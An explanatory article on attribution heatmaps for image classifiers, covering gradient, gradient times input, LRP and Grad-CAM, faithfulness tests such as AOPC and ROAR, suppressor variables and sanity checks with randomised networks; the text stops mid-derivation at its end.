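# How the quality of attribution heatmaps depends on the classifier's accuracy and its training data

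## What is an attribution heatmap, and what counts as a good one?

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "doctor" and "nurse", or the ten digits. An engineer chooses the function's general form, now usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights slightly after each batch of labelled examples, until the right class tends to get the highest score. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of unseen test images that the classifier labels correctly.

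An attribution heatmap, or heatmap for short, is an image that gives each pixel or region of the input a number for its contribution to a classifier's output. Heatmaps are meant to show which parts of a picture produced that output, which even a high accuracy does not reveal. Software usually displays the numbers as colours laid over the photograph. The procedure that computes them is called an attribution method. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide for newcomers, that practitioners read the same heatmap in different ways, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

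Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the score of a pixel $p$ as

$$h_p = \mathcal{H}(x, f, p)$$

where $x$ is the image and $f$ the classifier. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, include the class as well, because one picture can have a map for "3" and a different map for "9". With $f$ inside the brackets, a heatmap is a fact about a picture and a classifier together. Swap the classifier and the map may change although the picture has not, which is why Samek and colleagues could argue that a poor classifier limits the quality of the map whatever the method.

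### Four ways to compute one

All four methods below work backwards through the network, so it helps to know what a network does forwards. It consists of layers of small units. Unit $j$ multiplies each activation $a_i$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

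A very common $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero.

The **gradient** is the oldest of the four. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier so simple that nobody needs a heatmap for it, a linear one, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear overall, but close to one particular image it behaves roughly like a linear function, and the weights of that local stand-in are the partial derivatives of the class score. A colour pixel has three of them, one per channel $c$, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value:

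$$h_p = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right|$$

One backward pass computes the whole map, which measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Samek and colleagues object that sensitivity does not explain a decision, because the derivative shows what would make a picture more or less like a car, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. Taking the absolute value also discards whether the score would rise or fall.

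**Gradient times input** multiplies the derivative by the input's own value:

$$h_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input went to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates how this product differs from the gradient alone with an example about money. Suppose that capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the capital if put into the second investment. But the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct,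 although they put the two investments in opposite order. Multiplying by the input has a drawback for images, because an input of exactly zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient. A black background can therefore show up in the map only if black is encoded as a nonzero number.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, starts from the output score itself and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Write $R_j^{(l+1)}$ for the share (the "relevance") of unit $j$ in layer $l+1$. The conservation rule requires each layer to hold the same total:

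$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}$$

so that in the end the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. How much goes to which unit is a separate choice. Under the epsilon rule, unit $i$ collects relevance in proportion to its contribution $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

The term $\epsilon$ reduces the shares of relevance when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and two units below contribute 3 and 1 to it. With $\epsilon = 0$, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. If the contributions are 3 and −2 instead, the denominator shrinks to 1 and the shares become 18 and −12, which still add up to 6 but are far larger than the relevance being divided. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 halves the shares to 9 and −6, which add up to 3 instead of 6. The tutorial *Robust Explainability*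 (2021) describes $\epsilon$ as a term that absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. Conservation therefore holds only approximately.

LRP scores keep their sign, so a heatmap can show evidence both for and against a class. Samek and colleagues computed a map for the class "9" on a picture of a 3. The gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, was scored as evidence against a 9, while the gap at the lower left was scored as evidence for it.

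In many networks, LRP with the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input. When $\epsilon$ is negligibly small and the denominator includes the bias, the denominator for an active ReLU is the unit's own activation. That activation is also a factor in the numerator one layer up, so the two cancel. This leaves the input's value times the weights along each path, summed over the paths, which is gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues give the derivation, and Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. (With sigmoid or softplus units, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps.) Agreement between the two methods on a ReLU network is therefore not independent confirmation of either.

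**Grad-CAM** stops short of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each of which records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for that grid. Then they add the grids up with those weights and set negative totals to zero:

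$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, and stretching it over the photograph gives the soft blobs that most people now associate with heatmaps. They used the ReLU to keep only regions that raise the score, because without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well. As a result, the maps never show evidence against a class.

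### What "good" can mean

People praise heatmaps for at least four qualities. The one that matters most for understanding a classifier is **faithfulness**, how well the map reflects what the classifier used. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their heatmaps by masking patches of an image, recording how much the classifier's score changed, and comparing those changes with the map. The rank correlation was 0.254 over 2,510 images, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. Neither is high, since a correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

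One might hope to skip such indirect checks and compare the map with the right answer. For photographs there is none. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, anyone who knew what mattered to the model would have no need to estimate it. A **ground-truth heatmap** exists only when somebody generated the data by a known rule. Hooker and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 16 features of which only four carry the label:

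$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is zero outside its first four entries, and $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ are noise. The correct ranking puts those four features on top. That ranking describes the data, but a trained model may also use other features. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, so a linear model can use the other twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it. A heatmap faithful to such a model has to give those twelve some weight, which would lower its score when it is compared with the ground truth.

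**Human alignment** is how closely the map matches the regions people mark as important. Researchers identify these regions by recording where people look or click. On a different task, answering questions about pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.136 between Grad-CAM and human attention maps, which is above chance but still weak. Ancona and colleagues think judging maps by eye introduces a strong bias, because people will favour the method whose maps fit their expectations, possibly over one that reflects the network more accurately.

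The last criterion is **simplicity**. A sparse map with a few clear regions is easier to use than a speckled one. It also compresses better, so file size is an easy way to measure simplicity. On images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Samek and colleagues found that PNG files averaged 154 kilobytes for LRP maps and 177 for gradient maps. They treat simplicity as an auxiliary criterion, and it can hardly be more than that, because a useless map with a single bright dot in the same corner for every image would compress better than either.

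A heatmap can be faithful to a network without matching what a person expects to see. Ancona and colleagues used two methods to explain a network's score for a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. Occlusion, which blanks one pixel at a time and records the change in the score, did not. Someone who expects a heatmap to trace the ink would conclude that integrated gradients had marked nothing, but the hole is a good part of what makes the digit a zero. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order each map ranked them and tracked the output. Occlusion's order had the larger effect over the first few pixels, but integrated gradients' order did from about 20 pixels on. Their explanation is that no single pixel in the middle matters much, while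 removing several together does.

In other cases the map looks wrong because the classifier has learned something wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each. Grad-CAM marked faces and hairstyles rather than the stethoscopes or uniforms a person would look for. Of the doctor images, 78% showed men, while 93% of the nurse images showed women, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses. A map that matched human expectations would have hidden this problem. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

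An odd map can also be a bad one. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) includes a photograph of a camera in which most of the high-gradient pixels lie outside the camera. The network may have relied on the background, or the gradient may be a poor measure of importance, and looking at the picture isn't enough to tell which.

### Measuring faithfulness by destroying the picture

Samek and colleagues proposed a test that they call region perturbation. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by the heatmap, most relevant first. Replace the pixels of the top region with random values, run the classifier again and note the score. Then destroy the next region as well, without restoring the one before, and carry on down the ranking. If the heatmap has found what the classifier used, the score collapses early. The summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

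$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ regions have gone, $L$ the number of regions destroyed, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. For one image and three regions the calculation looks like this:

| Regions destroyed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum of falls | AOPC |
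|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, heatmap order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Fall from 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Score, random order | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | | |
| Fall from 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | about 0.09 |

Damaging the image in random order also produces a positive AOPC, because almost any damage lowers the score, so an AOPC means little without that baseline next to it. The maximum AOPC also depends on the image's starting score. If scores cannot fall below zero, the best possible map in this example reaches 0.9 × 3/4, or 0.675. For an image that starts at a score of 0.3, the maximum is 0.225. A comparison of AOPC between two classifiers is therefore partly a comparison of how confident they are.

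In the original experiments, Samek and colleagues destroyed the first 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 images from each of three data sets. They explained whichever class the network predicted, so the test needed no labels. LRP had a higher AOPC than the gradient on all three data sets. Such rankings may not carry over to other settings, since Eiras-Franco and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the patch size or the fill considerably altered the outcome of faithfulness tests. They suggest replacing the random baseline with the same ranking in reverse. On a small data set with ten features, where they could score all 3,628,800 possible rankings, the gap between a ranking and its reverse put about 85% of pairs in the right order of quality. It took more than six random baselines to match that.

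The main objection to perturbation is that it produces images unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because important pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues tested this with a network that labels 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks as most important in both the training and test images, trains new networks from scratch, and measures how much their accuracy drops. By this measure, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

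A drawback of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the network being tested is no longer the one the heatmap explains. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution baselines, notes that AOPC measures one particular model, whereas ROAR is more informative about whether a method finds the key features of the data set. The 16-feature example shows how much this difference can matter. When Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative features first, the original model lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until the four informative features began to be removed. They attribute the early loss to the lack of retraining. But if a model was using the twelve features to cancel the shared noise, its loss of accuracy would be real, and a faithful heatmap should predict it.

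ROAR also tends to give better scores to heatmaps that highlight contiguous blobs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) tested the effect of blurring finished heatmaps without consulting the classifier. Such blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the deleted area seems to be responsible. On bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. The two methods that did best in the 2018 benchmark, which average the squares or take the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, also tended to remove whole objects, so they may owe part of their lead to shape. AOPC remains the more direct measure of what a given classifier used, as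 long as the images, patch size and fill stay the same throughout the comparison.

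## Why would a heatmap be limited by the classifier it explains?

The claim that a classifier limits its heatmaps comes from a short passage in the 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues, which a journal published in 2017. Under the heading "What makes a good heatmap?", they wrote that the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier's performance as well as on the attribution method. Performance depends in turn on the model and on the amount and quality of its training data. They made three more specific statements:

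- A random classifier gives random heatmaps.
- If a class is missing from the training data (their example is the digit 3), the classifier cannot learn which strokes or gaps distinguish it, so "explanations can only be as good as the data provided to the classifier".
- Heatmaps become more intuitive as accuracy rises.

They presented the last of these as their experience, and added that human and classifier explanations are not guaranteed to match. A heatmap shows what the classifier relied on, which may differ from the object's outline. A classifier may recognise a half-hidden bicycle by its rider, or a digit by the absence of a stroke. It may also rely on the overall statistics of the image, which have no single location for a heatmap to mark.

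Samek and colleagues tested only the link with accuracy, briefly comparing AOPC with the classifier's performance at successive stages of training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. AOPC measures how fast the classifier's own score falls, so the experiment did not test whether the heatmaps became more intuitive. Their claims about random classifiers and missing classes rested on argument alone.

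Another result from Samek and colleagues bears on training data, although they did not set out to study it. They used a single network, trained on scene photographs from MIT Places, to compute heatmaps for new images from that collection and for images from SUN397, a different collection of scenes. On the MIT Places images, gradient maps at first did clearly better than a random ranking of regions, but on SUN397 they did worse than random. Their explanation is that the SUN397 images lie outside the range in which training had shaped $f$ properly, so its derivatives there mean little. LRP suffered less, as did deconvolution, an older method that sends the output back through the network's filters. The two collections may also differ in other ways, so the result suggests, but does not establish, that the training data caused the difference.

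### Rebuilding the argument

Samek and colleagues do not spell out why the limit should hold, but the formula $h_p = \mathcal{H}(x, f, p)$ supplies most of the reasoning:

1. An attribution method computes the heatmap from the picture $x$ and the classifier $f$, and from nothing else.
2. Whatever $f$ contains about the classes came from training.
3. The method itself contributes no knowledge of the classes.

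So if a heatmap correctly marks what makes a picture a 3 rather than an 8, that information must have come from $f$, and before that from the training data. Information theory gives a compact way to write this. Let $R$ be the true rule that links pictures to classes, and $D$ the training data. For a given picture, the rule can affect the heatmap only through the chain $R \to D \to f \to h$. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

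$$I(R; h \mid x) \;\le\; I(R; f \mid x) \;\le\; I(R; D \mid x)$$

where $I(R; h \mid x)$ is the amount of information the heatmap carries about the rule for someone who already has the picture. If $f$ has picked up nothing about the rule, the left side is zero whatever the method.

The inequality is about information, and accuracy is only a rough guide to how much information a classifier has. Suppose someone swaps the labels on an excellent digit classifier's outputs for 3 and 9. The classifier now gets nearly every 3 and 9 wrong, but everything it learned is still in the weights, and the heatmap for the output now labelled "9" is still a good heatmap for 3.

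Training data here includes the pictures used for pretraining, since many networks start from weights that somebody else trained on other pictures. A heatmap doesn't show which of these data a network learned a feature from. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a zebra's stripes without showing whether the network learned them from zebras or from unrelated patterns in the training set.

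### What the picture itself contributes

The methods described so far add no knowledge of the classes, but their maps can still look good without explaining the classifier's decision. Gradient times input and related methods multiply by the pixel values, so bright shapes in the picture can show through regardless of what the network has learned. Deconvolution restores some of the picture's layout because it uses the positions of the strongest responses in the network's pooling layers, which summarise small patches. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that deconvolution and guided backpropagation essentially recover part of the image, which is unrelated to the network's decision. That would explain why people find these maps easier to read than plain gradient maps, even though they depend less on the class.

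To examine how much of a heatmap can come from the picture alone, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so a network could use it as a clue to the class. In the second, half the pictures had the watermark regardless of class, which made it useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks.

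Networks trained with the clue did rely on it. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture and a random cat picture in the right order. AUROC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was no longer a clue.

They then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two variants of LRP. The LRP settings were those Lapuschkin and colleagues had used in 2019 to trace a horse classifier's decisions to a photographer's watermark. For each heatmap they divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was high for all the networks, even those trained on images without watermarks. It should have been much higher for the networks that relied on the watermark if heatmaps mainly reflected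 what a network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, and whether it had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge filter, which involves no classifier. The watermark also received substantially less importance when bright pixels had small values instead of large ones.

Two details weaken this result. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before measuring, which removes the difference between evidence for and evidence against a class. Watermarks can also disturb networks trained without them. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on the test set where mostly dogs had watermarks, so a faithful map should give the watermark some weight. Still, 3% is very little for networks that behaved so differently, so a bright watermark in a heatmap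 is poor evidence that the network learned to use it.

The limit therefore applies to the part of a heatmap that changes with the class or the classifier. The outline of a cat may stay the same when either changes, which is why even untrained networks can produce plausible maps.

### Good and bad classifiers, faithful and unfaithful methods

Call a classifier good if it relies on features that really do separate the classes, in new data as well as old. Combined with the faithfulness of the method, this gives four cases:

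| Classifier | Method | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Faithful | The evidence that separates the classes, possibly including background or an empty space where a stroke would be |
| Good | Unfaithful | Anything from speckle to a neat outline of the object; speckle may make people distrust a sound classifier |
| Bad | Faithful | The wrong evidence, or scattered marks: an odd map that is correct |
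| Bad | Unfaithful | Possibly a neat outline of the object, which hides the fault |

The doctor-and-nurse network was a bad classifier, and its heatmap was faithful enough to show that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Someone who has only the map cannot tell the four cases apart, since a neat outline of the object can appear in every row of the table except the one for a bad classifier with a faithful method. The 2015 claim applies to faithful methods, whose maps should improve when the classifier does. There is no reason to expect the same of a method that mostly reproduces the input image.

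Radiology has the same problem. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, calls overlap with the lesion a weak proxy for quality, because a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else. It therefore tests separately whether the classifier relies on the lesion. It also cites evidence that a map of where lesions typically occur can score higher on localisation than trained classifiers.

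In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether a heatmap can reveal a classifier's individual mistakes on chest X-rays. They trained two networks on images from one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network there and at two other sites, in the USA and Vietnam. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence barely improved error detection, with the area under the curve rising by at most 0.011. For one network, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals, so a doctor who had learned at one hospital to trust maps focused on the right place could be misled at another.

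### A perfect classifier can mark noise

Even the best row of the table has a catch. A classifier that never makes a mistake, explained by a faithful method, can produce a map that marks something unrelated to the class. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $d$ be noise independent of $y$, and let the classifier receive two features:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

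*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this arrangement with recordings of brain activity. One channel picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal.

The gradient of $f$ is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so gradient times input gives the scores $x_1$ and $-x_2$:

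| $y$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The two scores always add up to the output, 1. In the last row, $x_2$ gets all the credit, although $x_2$ alone predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it helps a model suppress noise in another feature.

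But the classifier needs $x_2$ to reach 100% accuracy. If $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best guess from $x_1$ alone is right 84% of the time. A classifier restricted to $x_1$ would have a map that marks only $x_1$, the informative feature. Using $x_2$ raises accuracy from 84% to 100% but adds noise to the map, so a more accurate classifier can have a worse map when the ground truth includes only informative features. The twelve uninformative features in the 16-feature example of Hooker and colleagues can act as suppressors in the same way.

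A suppressor can even get a larger weight than an informative channel. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the uninformative one 0.04. The optimal classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who read such weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place.

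Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular methods behave on a version of this problem with correlated Gaussian noise. The gradient and integrated gradients give the suppressor a nonzero score. So do LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. The size of the classifier's weight on the suppressor depends on the data, and the weight is zero when the noise in the two features is uncorrelated.

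Wilming and colleagues found that pixel flipping, the deletion test that Samek and colleagues generalised to regions, also assigns importance to the suppressor, so a perturbation test won't expose the problem.

The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them is the activation pattern proposed by Haufe and colleagues, which replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the output:

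$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

In the example above, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as desired. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Two classifiers with the same predictions therefore get the same pattern, even if one ignores an entire area of the image. The pattern removes the suppressor, but it doesn't show which features a particular classifier relies on.

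Whether a score for $x_2$ is a mistake depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects that judging features one at a time misses information that only their combination carries. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither is associated with the label by itself, but together they determine it, so it would be strange to call both unimportant. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such interactions.

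Haufe, Wilming and colleagues go further in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) and question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the heartbeat example, a stronger heartbeat changes both channels but not the output, while editing only $x_2$ in the recorded data does change the output. Gradient times input describes the effect of that edit, but a neuroscientist probably cares about the effect of the heartbeat. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects in front of the target could all be suppressors in photographs. A bird classifier might need the brightness of the sky to judge the colour of the feathers, and a viewer who saw the sky highlighted in the heatmap could easily mistake it for a shortcut.

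### True to the model or true to the data

The wider literature on feature importance contains a claim similar to the 2015 one. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) write that "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model", but they say this limit matters when the aim is to learn about the process that generated the data. An explanation meant to describe the model itself can be good even if the model is bad.

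In one experiment, a model was trained to predict pure noise from 20 random features. With few training examples, it overfitted and came to rely on some of the features. SHAP revealed which ones. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time in test data and records how much the error grows, rated all 20 irrelevant. Both results are correct, because SHAP describes the model and permutation importance measures its ability to predict.

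In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues compared three models against the known true effect of each feature. Linear regression fitted poorly and showed straight lines where the true effects were curved. A random forest overfitted and gave jagged curves. A support vector machine, which had low error on both training and test data, came closest to the true effects. These results illustrate the most plausible form of the 2015 claim, which is that a model that generalises better tends to give a better explanation when the question is about the world.

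Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the two aims call for different methods. They compare two kinds of Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates. Both use the model's expected output when only some features are known. The interventional kind fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational kind uses values that tend to occur with the known ones. For $y = 1$ and $d = 0.5$ in the suppressor example, with the same normal noise as before, the interventional scores are 1.5 and −0.5, the same as with gradient times input. The observational scores are about 0.95 and 0.05, because once $x_1 = 1.5$ is known, the label is very probably $+1$ and $x_2$ adds little.

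The observational kind can credit a feature that is not in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but it still got observational credit because it correlates with features in the model. They point out that this could help uncover a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute.

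They then compared the two kinds of score on two tasks, one suited to each. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average, one by one, in the order of the scores. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk much faster, so it would be more useful to someone who wants to change the model's decision. For the other task, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

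The gene experiment also showed that the choice of model can improve the ranking of genes. Chen and colleagues kept the interventional scores but replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. The new ranking recovered more of the true genes than the lasso's ranking had. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculation required for the observational scores took six hours.

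## Does a random classifier give a random heatmap?

Samek and colleagues expected a "random classifier" to give random heatmaps but did not define the term, which people use for at least three different things. The first is an untrained network, whose weights are drawn at random. The weights then stay fixed, so the network gives the same picture the same scores every time. The second is a network trained in the normal way on randomly shuffled labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled "7". Large networks can memorise such labels and fit the training set almost perfectly, but they do no better than chance on new pictures. The third is a classifier that outputs random numbers that don't depend on the picture.

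"Random heatmap" is also ambiguous. The 2015 paper's example is a set of randomly generated scores for a picture of a 3, which suggests that the term refers to a heatmap that looks like noise. In a weaker sense, a heatmap is random if it gives no information about the classes beyond what the picture already contains. By the data-processing inequality, all three classifiers give random heatmaps in this weaker sense, since none of them has learned anything about the rule that links pictures to classes. Whether the heatmaps also look like noise depends on the network and the attribution method.

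We don't need an experiment to predict the heatmaps of a classifier that outputs random numbers. If its scores don't depend on the picture, their derivative is zero at every pixel, so the gradient, gradient times input and Grad-CAM all give a blank map. Occlusion does give a random map, because the scores before and after blanking a pixel are separate random draws. With ten classes and scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the highest score averages 0.91, while the same class averages 0.5 in every later draw. Any heatmap therefore gets an AOPC of about 0.4, which looks respectable, and you can only tell that it is meaningless by comparing it with the AOPC of a random ranking, which is also 0.4.

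### Replacing the weights

For untrained networks, the standard experiment comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights are destroyed cannot be explaining what the network learned. Their test has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
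2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap for the same picture again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

On Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. A second version of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

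Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two heatmaps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To see how unrelated maps score, they compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

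They also ran a test with shuffled labels, for which they trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training labels and stayed at chance on test pictures. The heatmaps for test pictures were then compared with those of a network trained on the true labels. The results of both tests were roughly as follows:

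| Method | Weights randomised | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, though not by every measure | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs are scrambled | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |

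Guided backpropagation did worst. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to an X-ray of a child's hand, using a network trained to estimate bone age and a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. They reported that Grad-CAM passed, and it is usually described that way, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores clustered with those of guided backpropagation at the high end of the scale, so whether a method passes can depend on how similarity is measured.

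In the middle case, the object stays visible in the heatmap but the signs are lost, because the method multiplies by the input. Suppose 20% of a picture's pixels are white, the rest are zero, and we multiply the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients. The rank correlation between the two products is about 0 with the signs left in, but 0.98 for absolute values, because both products have zeros in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same difference in their networks. On Inception v3, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird after several more stages of randomisation. LRP with the epsilon rule should behave the same way on a ReLU network, where it is equivalent to gradient times input.

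Adebayo and colleagues illustrate shuffled labels with CT scans whose diagnoses are assigned at random. If a heatmap looks the same after the diagnoses are reassigned, it cannot have explained the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis. They concede that an analyst could mistake the integrated-gradients map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one. Their images were an unfavourable case, because multiplying by the input preserves shape best for digits on an empty background.

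### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation works like the gradient, except that it also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this change is enough to make an untrained network reproduce its input.

They start with a network that has a single layer of random filters. Take one small patch $y$ of the picture, and let $w^{(i)}$ be the weights of filter $i$ and $v_i$ the random weight that connects it to the output. The filter is active only if $w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0$. Up to scaling, the two methods then give the patch these scores:

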